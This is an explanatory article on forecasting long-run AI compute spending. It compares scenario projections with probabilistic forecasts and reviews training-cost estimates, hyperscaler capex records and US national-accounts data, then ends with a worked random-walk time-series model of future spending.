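# Probabilistic and scenario-based forecasts of long-run AI compute spending

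## What is being forecast, and how do the two approaches differ?

Forecasts of AI compute spending estimate how much companies and governments will spend on the chips, servers, networks, buildings and power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Short-range forecasts can use what companies have already announced. Forecasts for 2030 and beyond have to go past announced plans, and forecasters mostly do this in one of two ways. A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each range of outcomes, usually based on a statistical model fitted to past spending and sometimes on a panel's judgement. A scenario projection calculates what spending would be under certain assumptions. Most published sets of scenarios have high, medium and low cases, and most give no probabilities.

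The spending boom took off after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and is still under way, so nobody has seen how a boom of this kind ends. The main difficulty for the probabilistic approach is that this incomplete record may not support a probability distribution for 2035 or 2040.

### Quantities with similar names

Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasts comes from their counting different things. Even the computing cost of a single training run can be measured in two ways that give very different figures. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the training run used up only about $40 million in hardware value and energy. The chips remain useful after the run, so the second figure counts only the value they lose during it. Cottier and colleagues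 assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year as better chips arrive, so a 100-day run on new machines uses up roughly 9 percent of their price. They recommend using the purchase price to judge who can afford to build such models, and the value used up to judge whether a model is profitable.

Neither figure includes the experiments and abandoned attempts that come before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of released models.

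Capital expenditure (capex) is a company's yearly spending on long-lived assets, whether or not they relate to AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, for example. The most important companies here are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center firms: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks a similar group, and its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the capex of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion that year.

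Total yearly AI capex leaves out the warehouses and adds spending by the other buyers of AI hardware. It must also leave out rent, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies that have already bought the machines, and adding the rent would count the same hardware twice. "Private AI investment" is a different quantity. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports an expert panel's forecast that it will grow from $130 billion worldwide in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030. Five companies' capex had already passed $260 billion in 2025, so the panel cannot have been forecasting total spending on compute.

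Each year's purchases add to the installed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. The equivalent of perhaps 16 million was running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The stock can keep growing for years while yearly purchases stay flat, so a forecast of flat spending can still imply growing computing power.

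Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A dollar buys more operations on newer chips and on chips that are kept busy. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer than final runs do, so the final run's share of spending may understate its share of operations.

### From dollars to computing

One identity connects the purchase price of a cluster of chips to the size of the model it can train:

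training compute = hardware cost × peak FLOP per second per dollar × utilization × run length in seconds

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives realistic values for each term. A $3 billion cluster, about the size of the leading ones at the start of 2025, would have about 83,000 H100s at $36,000 each, including each chip's share of servers and networking. If each chip has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations per second, a 100-day run at 40 percent utilization would use about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

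The identity holds for the purchase price. If "training cost" means the value used up, multiplying by run length would count it twice, because a longer run already uses up more value. Cottier and colleagues found that the value used up by frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year. They divided this by the 1.2-fold yearly growth in run length and got an implied twofold yearly growth in purchase cost, compared with 2.5-fold in their direct estimate. They attribute the gap to the two calculations covering different sets of models, and its size gives some idea of how uncertain these growth rates are.

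Training compute is the product of hardware spending, price-performance (computing speed per dollar) and run length, so its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. In Epoch AI's central projection, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, price-performance 1.3-fold and run length about 1.13-fold. Dividing the first factor by the other two leaves roughly threefold growth for hardware spending. Epoch AI derived its spending trend this way, not by fitting a line to records of what developers paid, so any error in the other growth rates carries over into the spending figure.

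The same multiplication works for the whole industry if run length is left out. Hyperscaler capex has lately grown about 70 percent a year. Epoch AI measures the gain in price-performance across all AI chips sold since 2023 at 45 percent a year in current dollars, or 49 percent after adjusting for inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent for the adjusted figure. Capex is in current dollars, so the 45 percent figure is the one to use, and 1.7 × 1.45 is about 2.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts growth in the computing power of newly sold chips at 2.5-fold a year. The match is reassuring, though capex also covers buildings and much else besides chips.

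### Growth in logarithms and shares of output

Forecasters work in logarithms because changes then add up correctly over time, and a rise and a fall of the same proportion have the same size. Suppose a country's annual spending on AI computing doubles one year and halves the next. The percentage changes, +100 and −50, average +25 percent a year, yet spending is back where it began. In natural logarithms the changes are +0.69 and −0.69, which cancel. Logarithms also turn products into sums, so the logarithm of the 4.6-fold growth above is about 1.5, the sum of 1.14 for spending, 0.26 for price-performance and 0.12 for run length.

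Doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of spending. If the country's spending grows 40 percent a year, its logarithm rises by 0.34 a year and spending doubles about every two years. Some authors prefer base-ten logarithms and measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The industry's 2.5-fold yearly growth is 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every nine months.

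AI computing's share of output is spending on it divided by gross domestic product (GDP), so the share's growth in logarithms is the growth of spending minus the growth of GDP. If the same country produces $10 trillion a year and spends 1 percent of it on AI computing, 5 percent annual growth in output and 40 percent annual growth in spending would raise the share to about 18 percent after ten years. Just after year sixteen, the share would pass 100 percent, which is impossible, so spending growth must slow before then. Forecasters can ignore this limit when looking one year ahead, but not twenty.

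When spending is given as a share of output, the denominator also needs to be named, such as world output or US GDP. Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, and described this as almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of US GDP. The US figure is a size comparison rather than a true share, because part of the spending takes place outside the United States.

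### Two kinds of answer for 2030

The table compares the two approaches on a single target, the purchase cost of the largest training cluster in 2030. Epoch AI's three published scenarios are on the left. The probabilistic forecast on the right is invented for comparison.

| | Scenario projection (Epoch AI) | Probabilistic forecast (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $30 billion, if AI progress disappoints and investment levels off once current projects finish | $40 billion, with a 10 percent chance of less |
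| Middle | $200 billion, if training compute keeps growing at its historical rate | $150 billion, with equal chances of more and less |
| High | $1 trillion, if investors expect widespread automation soon and construction speeds up | $600 billion, with a 10 percent chance of more |

The outer figures on the right form an 80 percent prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a probability of 80 percent. If a forecaster issues many such intervals, readers can check whether about four in five contain the outcome. Epoch AI's scenarios, in the left-hand column, cannot be tested this way, because a scenario is wrong only if its assumptions hold and spending still differs from its projection. If the largest cluster of 2030 costs $2 trillion, or $15 billion, the scenarios' assumptions will have failed to hold.

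"High" and "low" scenarios are not the ends of a prediction interval unless the forecaster says they are and has some basis for it. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online forecasting textbook, warns that each scenario may have a low probability of occurring. Epoch AI presents its outer cases as plausible extremes without assigning them probabilities. In its conservative case, investment levels off rather than falls, because its researchers thought the long growth trend and the construction already planned made a downturn hard to believe. None of the scenarios includes a fall in spending, and readers cannot tell from them how likely one is.

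A high case can also be much less likely than it looks because of how modellers assemble it. Suppose spending is the product of three independent inputs with equal uncertainty in logarithms, and the high case sets each input at a level it has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The product then has only about a 1.3 percent chance of exceeding the high case, because the three inputs are seldom all high at once. If the inputs tend to move together, as investment and AI progress probably do, the chance is between 1.3 and 10 percent.

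Published charts can blur the distinction further. Epoch AI draws 80 percent intervals around each of its three projections for the number of large models. These intervals cover uncertainty in price-performance, run length and how computing is spread across models, but not in investment, which each scenario fixes in advance. The 80 percent therefore applies only if spending follows that scenario's path. An 80 percent interval for the number of large models across all scenarios would also require probabilities for the spending paths.

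A medium case is also not necessarily a median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Epoch AI calls its middle scenario the median but did not calculate it as one. The researchers first extrapolated to a largest cluster of roughly $300 billion in 2030, then cut this to $200 billion after working out that the implied demand for electricity was too high. The chosen path roughly agreed with the average of 13 colleagues' forecasts of investment in 2028, which is some support for treating it as central.

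Even when a forecast gives a full distribution, its "central" value is ambiguous, because spending forecasts usually have a long upper tail that separates the median, the average and the most likely value. For example, if the natural logarithm of spending follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the median is $1 trillion, the average is about $1.4 trillion and the most likely value is about $530 billion. A "medium" projection might be any of the three.

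Many widely quoted forecasts give a single number, without probabilities or scenarios. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a consensus path that reaches about $1.2 trillion in 2030. Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* covers data centers worldwide, so the two forecasts do not estimate the same quantity. Dell'Oro's figure for 2030 is nearly double the one it published in January 2026. Readers of the January forecast had no way of knowing that such a large revision was possible.

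### Who needs probabilities

People who forecast when AI will reach some level of capability most need a probability distribution for spending, because they forecast the probability that AI will reach that level by a given date. Epoch AI built an interactive model that uses projected investment, among other inputs, to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced some of the model's inputs with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which had asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of spending on the largest AI experiment in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Epoch AI's default was spending growth of 34 to 91 percent a year, while the answers of the superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records, implied 6 to 11 percent. Using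 the superforecasters' inputs moved the model's median arrival date from 2036 to 2065, and spending growth accounted for more of the shift than any other input.

A scenario is enough to answer a conditional question. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted OpenAI's projection of its compute spending from dollars to operations and estimated how much a slowdown after 2028 would delay AI agents. In their model, agents that complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. They assume that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. They did not need to estimate how likely OpenAI's spending path was, so a reader who wants the probability of such agents by 2030 would have to add that estimate.

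Grid planners mostly want a range to prepare for. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* explains that a data center can open within two or three years, while power plants and transmission lines take longer, so the agency presents three alternative cases alongside its base case. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA also judges that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but it does not quantify the change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* provides a partial check in physical units. Its expert panel's median forecast is 92 gigawatts of very large data centers by the end of 2030, which is within the IEA's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

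Investors have to commit to a single quantity, not a range. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* warns them that building too much strands assets and building too little means falling behind. It gives totals of $3.7 trillion, $5.2 trillion and $7.9 trillion for capital spending on AI data centers through 2030. If each unit of unmet demand costs an investor three times as much as each idle unit, the investor should build up to the 75th percentile of demand, because until then three times the chance of needing another unit exceeds the chance of not needing it. McKinsey gives no probabilities for its three totals, so investors cannot use them to find that percentile.

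Regulators who set compute thresholds can often manage with scenarios. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI projects that 61, 235 or 528 notable models will exceed a threshold ten times higher by 2030, depending on the scenario. Only one model exceeded that higher threshold in early 2025, so in all three scenarios a regulator using it would need either to hire more staff or to raise the threshold over time. Because the projections vary so widely, probabilities would help the regulator decide how many staff to hire.

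## What records of AI compute spending exist?

Statistical forecasts of AI compute spending rely on data about past spending, but no official record exists. The hyperscalers do not report how much of their capex goes to AI, and developers rarely disclose what a training run cost, so researchers have pieced together partial records from other data. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of individual training runs. Epoch AI added up five companies' capex by quarter, and Wachter and Wachter (2026) did so by year in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Klein (2026) tracks computing investment in the US national accounts in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts hyperscaler capex to estimate AI investment worldwide.

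| Record | Starts | Frequency | Usable observations | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of frontier training runs (Cottier and colleagues) | October 2015 | One per model | 41, ending in December 2023 | $40 million for GPT-4, the costliest in the sample |
| Training compute of notable models | 1950s | One per model | None in dollars | In operations only |
| Capex of five hyperscalers (Wachter and Wachter) | 2022 | Yearly | 4 | $381 billion in 2025; $755 billion forecast for 2026 |
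| Capex of the same five (Epoch AI) | First quarter of 2022 | Quarterly | 16, of which 11 go into the growth estimate | Nearly $500 billion in 2025 |
| US investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-center shells (Klein) | 2009 | Quarterly | 15 since ChatGPT's launch | 2.5 percent of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026 |
| AI investment above the 2022 level (Goldman Sachs) | 2023 | Yearly | 3, plus a forecast | About $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the US in 2026 |

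### The cost of training runs

Cottier and colleagues began with a database of 796 notable models. It had compute estimates for 276 of those published between October 2015 and December 2023, and their main sample is 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when they came out. For each one they calculated the hardware value that the run used up:

training cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

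In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the assumed 28 percent yearly loss of value, expressed as a natural logarithm. The formula uses chip-hours, the number of chips times the hours each one ran, because developers rarely disclose how long a run took. Cottier and colleagues also added an allowance for networking equipment and the cost of electricity.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these costs gives growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The line accounts for 58 percent of the variation, so many models lie well above or below it. Pricing the chip-hours at cloud rental rates gives costs about twice as high on average but almost the same growth, 2.5 times a year. Leaving out models that ran on Google's TPUs raises growth more, to 3.0 times a year, but only 22 models remain. Google designs these chips itself,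 and outsiders have to estimate what they cost to make.

If costs follow the central trend from GPT-4, released in March 2023, the most expensive training run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth rates at the two ends of the 90 percent interval give about $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion. This range doesn't include the variation of individual models around the trend.

The choice of models can affect the estimated growth rate even more than this interval suggests. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), covered 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 and found that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. For the 25 "large-scale" systems published since late 2015, costs grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold. These systems used unusually large amounts of compute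 for their time. They included two very expensive versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which came early in the sample and made later models look less extreme. Selecting models by their compute rank at release seems to give steadier estimates. In a separate analysis of training compute, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in growth between the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models.

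A ranking still depends on knowing how much compute the models used, and companies now disclose little about their runs. Only 22 models in that analysis had an estimate of utilization. In a rare disclosure, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2025). Cottier and colleagues' trend implies about $200 million for the most expensive run at that date. Both figures could be right, since Sonnet may not have been among the largest runs, but the difference is a reason not to guess a model's cost from its abilities.

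In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's account of the statement, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. At early-2025 hardware prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses up roughly $90 million in hardware value.

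Errors of this kind distort measured growth only if they change over time. If every estimate were double the true value, the growth rate would be the same. But if the estimates were accurate in 2020, when developers still published details, and double the true value by 2026, measured growth of 2.4 times a year would correspond to true growth of about 2.1 times. Kaplan's remark therefore gives little reason to doubt the 2.4-fold estimate, which uses no model later than 2023. It is a bigger problem for anyone updating the series with outside estimates of recent models.

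The database of notable models also includes systems from the 1950s, but converting their compute into spending would require the price of computing at each date, the utilization of each run, and the length of time the owner kept the hardware. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI attempted the conversion only from 2009 onward, and it still had to assume 35 percent utilization and a two-year hardware life for every system. The study's fitted line starts at a training cost of two cents. Researchers who spent that little were probably using a machine they already had, so growth from that level is weak evidence of how much companies are willing to invest.

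### Hyperscaler capex

Company filings give firmer numbers, because auditors check them, but they cover far more than training. Most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than the work of frontier labs, by Epoch AI's estimate. Wachter and Wachter's table gives capex in billions of dollars for the five companies that do most of the building:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
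|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Because the total was flat at first, its growth rate depends on the starting year. It grew 35 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, but 59 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the same companies' capex at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, or growth of about 33 percent a year. Epoch AI fits its trend to the 11 quarters from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the end of 2025, and gets 72 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 78 percent. The interval is narrow because those quarters lie close to an exponential curve. It does not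 account for the choice of starting quarter, which affects the estimate much more.

Estimates of capital spending in 2025 differ even though the year is over. Wachter and Wachter give $381 billion for five companies. The Financial Times counted $410 billion for four of them, excluding Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion*. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $416 billion for the same four. With Oracle included, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives nearly $500 billion. TrendForce forecasts $830 billion in 2026 for nine companies, four of them Chinese, which Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026) reports as growth of 79 percent. That implies about $464 billion in 2025 for the nine, less than Epoch AI's total for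 only five of them.

Differences between fiscal and calendar years explain part of the spread. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, and Wachter and Wachter assign both companies' 2022 to 2025 figures to the calendar year in which each fiscal year ends. If spending grows 70 percent a year, a fiscal year that ends six months before the calendar year includes about 23 percent less spending. Epoch AI avoids most of this discrepancy by matching fiscal quarters to calendar quarters.

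Leases also make a large difference. A finance lease resembles a purchase on credit, because the company uses a server or building for most of its working life and records it as an asset. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. On their earnings calls, Microsoft includes new finance leases in capex, Meta instead includes repayments on its leases, and Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. For all five companies, Epoch AI adds new finance leases to cash purchases, estimating where the filings don't give the exact figure. It leaves out operating leases, so its total still understates what the companies are adding.

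In July 2026, Microsoft cut its capex forecast for the calendar year from $190 billion to $175 billion because of an accounting change, while leaving its spending plans unchanged, according to CNA's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI*. The company had extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25, and Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* explains that more of its future leases will therefore count as operating leases. Companies commonly classify a lease as a finance lease only if it covers at least about 75 percent of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one. Unless a trend fitted to reported capex is corrected for this change, the $15 billion of reclassified spending will look like a slowdown.

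Some spending does not appear as capex in the five companies' accounts. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI developer xAI and four "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI hardware, spent another $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Hyperscalers rent some of this capacity, but they book the rent as an operating expense, so adding the neoclouds' capex to the table does not count any spending twice. Hardware under a finance lease can be double-counted, because the company that bought it and the company leasing it from the buyer may both report it as capex.

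The gap in coverage could widen. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift toward leases, joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles (separate companies that own and finance a particular project) as capex outgrows the hyperscalers' cash flow. Klein points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, which have mostly rented computing capacity, are preparing to invest heavily in their own. So far, however, the share of the world's AI computing power owned by the five hyperscalers has risen, from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Some of the growth in their capex may therefore reflect their larger share rather than growth in the world total.

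The filings also include substantial spending on things other than AI. Amazon's $220 billion budget for 2026 covers robots and satellites as well as data centers (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Higher spending also doesn't always buy more computing. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its original $190 billion forecast to higher prices for memory chips and other components. A record of spending should include that $25 billion, but a forecaster who converts dollars into operations using an older price trend will overstate the computing they bought.

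The latest figures are well above those in Wachter and Wachter's table, which dates from June 2026. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that the five companies spent $330 billion in the first half of the year and that analysts expected another $469 billion in the second, or about $800 billion in total. In the third quarter, Amazon spent more than $77 billion on property and equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations*. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, gives more than $51 billion for Alphabet, up from $44.9 billion in the second quarter, and $45.2 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft had forecast $50 billion and said it fell short because other cloud companies delivered computing capacity late. Klein adds SpaceX to the five and finds that the six were spending at an annual rate of $1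 trillion, three times the rate at the start of 2025.

### US national accounts

Government investment statistics began long before the AI boom and use the same definitions for every company, but they have no separate line for AI. AI spending is included in broader categories such as computer equipment, software and research (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). Analysts have to infer AI's share from how far these categories have risen above an earlier trend.

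Epoch AI's estimate is the sum of three figures. The first two are computer investment above its 2015–2022 trend as a share of GDP, all of which Epoch attributes to AI, and the Census Bureau's figure for data-center construction. The third is spending on networking equipment, which Epoch estimates mainly from the sales and market share of Arista, a maker of network switches. The networking estimate looks fragile because it relies on a chain of market-research estimates and assumes that 70 percent of the equipment goes to the United States. But even a large error would barely change the total, since the main networking component is only about $25 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of GDP.

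The assumption about the trend matters more, because nobody can observe what companies would have spent on computers without AI. The excess over the trend understates AI spending if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI servers, and overstates it if ordinary purchases would have sped up anyway. However, Epoch AI found that computer investment has closely followed net imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to US customers since mid-2023, which is good evidence that AI accounts for most of the rise.

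Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* uses this method to estimate that the share has roughly doubled. Klein found a similar increase using slightly different categories. Investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-center shells was 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. The difference, 1.2 percent of GDP, is a rough estimate of the investment due to AI. It is probably slightly low because the average includes the first two years of the boom.

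Buying imported equipment adds to investment but not to GDP. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, statisticians count the purchase as investment and subtract the same amount as an import. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts US imports of such computers and their parts at nearly $400 billion a year, adjusted for inflation. ING's James Knightley calculates that technology investment, including software, accounted for half of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues found a much smaller contribution in 2025 after subtracting them. Forecasts of compute spending should include imports, since they are part of what buyers spend.

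The quarterly figures are also uneven. Carpinelli and colleagues report that investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. A volatility estimate based on a few quarters like these depends heavily on which ones are included.

### AI investment as a share of output

Goldman Sachs tries to correct hyperscaler capex for several of these problems. It starts from the consensus forecast of $794 billion in 2026 and subtracts what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI. It adds spending by other companies exposed to AI, including private and foreign ones, and leaves out finance leases where including them might count the same hardware twice. It then uses the reported locations of projects to estimate the US share. The result is about $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the US.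 By these estimates, the unadjusted forecast understates world spending and overstates US spending by about $200 billion each.

Two cross-checks gave almost the same totals for 2026. One used the gross profits of companies exposed to the buildout, and the other used government investment data and international trade data. The agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent. The profits check also measures a change from 2022, and the government-data check counts an increase in investment, so all the estimates could miss AI spending from before the boom.

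Subtracting a fixed baseline greatly raises the growth rate. Wachter and Wachter's total rose 69 percent in 2025, but subtracting $155 billion, their figure for 2022, from the 2024 and 2025 totals leaves a remainder that more than tripled, from $71 billion to $226 billion. Sales of AI chips support the slower rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* measures 2.5-fold yearly growth in their computing power from 2024, which implies that spending grew only about 1.7-fold a year. The two rates most likely differ because some of the baseline was already going to AI, or because companies have since diverted ordinary capex to it. Goldman Sachs' subtraction gives a reasonable estimate of spending in 2026, when the baseline is small relative to the total, but it is a poor basis for a growth rate that includes the early years.

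Each choice of what to count also produces its own share of output:

| What the share counts | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies' worldwide capex, 2026 forecast (Wachter and Wachter) | US GDP | 2.4 percent |
| AI investment in the US, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | US GDP | 1.8 percent |
| AI investment worldwide, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | World GDP | 0.9 percent |
| US investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-center shells, third quarter of 2026 (Klein) | US GDP | 2.5 percent |
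| The same, minus its 2009–2024 average | US GDP | 1.2 percent |

Wachter and Wachter's 2.4 percent figure divides worldwide spending by US output. It also includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out the neoclouds. Goldman Sachs' 1.8 percent divides US spending by US output, which makes it the better figure to compare with earlier American investment booms. Klein's 2.5 percent is close to Wachter and Wachter's figure only by coincidence, since he counts ordinary office computers and leaves out everything built abroad.

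The choice of definition matters just as much for past years. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2022 and 1.2 percent in 2025. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts hyperscaler capex at 0.3 percent in 2019 and 1.4 percent in 2025. Joining Slok's 2019 figure to Wachter and Wachter's 2025 figure would give a longer series, but part of its growth would come from the change of definition.

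## How does a time-series model turn past variation into simulated futures?

A time-series model describes statistically how a quantity changes from one period to the next. Of these records, the yearly capex of the five hyperscalers is the easiest to model this way. The forecaster estimates the average and variation of past spending growth, then simulates thousands of futures in which growth has the same average and variation. The spread of those futures is the probability distribution.

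### The random walk with drift

The simplest such model is a random walk with drift. Each year the natural logarithm of spending changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log spending this year = log spending last year + drift + shock

The shocks average zero, and one year's shock doesn't help predict the next year's. Their standard deviation is called the volatility. Most forecasters assume the shocks follow a bell curve.

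Both quantities can be estimated from the five yearly totals that Wachter and Wachter compiled. The calculation treats their June forecast for 2026 as an observation.

| Year | Capex of the five companies ($ billion) | Growth in logarithms | Growth minus drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | | |
| 2023 | 150 | −0.033 | −0.429 |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.410 | 0.014 |
| 2025 | 381 | 0.522 | 0.126 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 0.684 | 0.288 |

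The drift is the average of the four growth rates, 0.396, or about 49 percent a year. For the volatility, square the numbers in the last column, add them up, divide by three and take the square root, which gives 0.307. (Dividing by three instead of four corrects for having measured the deviations from an average of the same four numbers.)

The totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025 affect only the volatility, not the drift. As Nau (2014) points out in *Notes on the random walk model*, the yearly changes add up to the difference between the last value and the first, so the average change depends only on those two values and the number of years between them.

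To simulate one future, the computer starts from $755 billion and draws a shock for each year. Suppose the shocks for 2027 to 2030 are +0.10, −0.50, +0.20 and zero. Spending rises to $1.24 trillion, falls to $1.12 trillion, then rises to $2.03 trillion and $3.01 trillion. Without shocks, it would have reached $3.68 trillion in 2030. This path ends 18 percent lower because the shocks sum to −0.20 and a random walk has no tendency to return to its earlier path after a shock.

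The computer repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and sorts the values for 2030. Their median is about $3.7 trillion. Leaving out the lowest 250 and the highest 250 gives a 95 percent prediction interval of about $1.1 trillion to $12 trillion.

For a model this simple, a formula gives the same percentiles as simulation. Simulation is more useful for questions about whole paths, such as whether spending falls at least once by 2030. The chance of that is about one in three, compared with about 10 percent for a fall in any one year.

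### Why the interval is so wide

The interval of $1.1 trillion to $12 trillion treats the drift and volatility as known exactly, although both are estimates from four growth rates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the correction. Let σ be the volatility, m the number of observed growth rates and τ the horizon in years. The error in a forecast of log spending is then

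forecast error = sum of τ future shocks + τ × (true drift − estimated drift)

Each future shock has a variance of σ². Variances add when shocks are independent, so τ of them have a variance of τσ². The estimated drift is an average of m growth rates, each with variance σ², so its own variance is σ²/m. The forecaster applies that estimate τ times over, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives σ²τ²/m. Past shocks caused the error in the drift, and they are independent of future ones, so the two parts also add:

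forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated drift. The two terms are equal for 2030 because the horizon, τ, and the length of the record, m, are both four years. At longer horizons, the drift term is larger. For 2035, it contributes 20.25σ², while nine years of shocks contribute 9σ². Including the drift term widens the 2030 interval to about $0.7 trillion to $20 trillion.

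The volatility is also uncertain, because four growth rates can easily lie closer together than is typical. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when the sample is small. With four growth rates, it has three degrees of freedom, and a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard deviations on either side of the median instead of 1.96. This widens the 2030 interval to about $0.2 trillion to $58 trillion. A simulation gives the same result if it draws each path's drift and volatility from values consistent with the four growth rates before drawing the yearly shocks.

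The upper end is far above US GDP, which would be about $35 trillion in 2030 if it kept growing at the 3 percent a year that Wachter and Wachter assume. The calculated chance of capex exceeding US GDP that year is about 4 percent, but this figure is not credible because the model doesn't limit the share of output that companies can spend. The lower end is less than a third of the spending forecast for 2026. Four growth rates alone cannot rule out either extreme at the 95 percent level.

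Allowing for uncertainty in the volatility has an even larger effect on the chance of a crash. With the same data, the chance that spending at least halves in 2027 is about one in 5,000 if the drift and volatility are treated as known, but about one in 40 if both are treated as estimates.

The average also stops being usable, though the median does not. When the logarithm of spending follows a Student's t distribution, the average level of spending is infinite, because the rare enormous outcomes are too large for their low probabilities to offset. We can still calculate an average from the 10,000 simulated paths, but a handful of them would determine it, and another run could give a very different answer.

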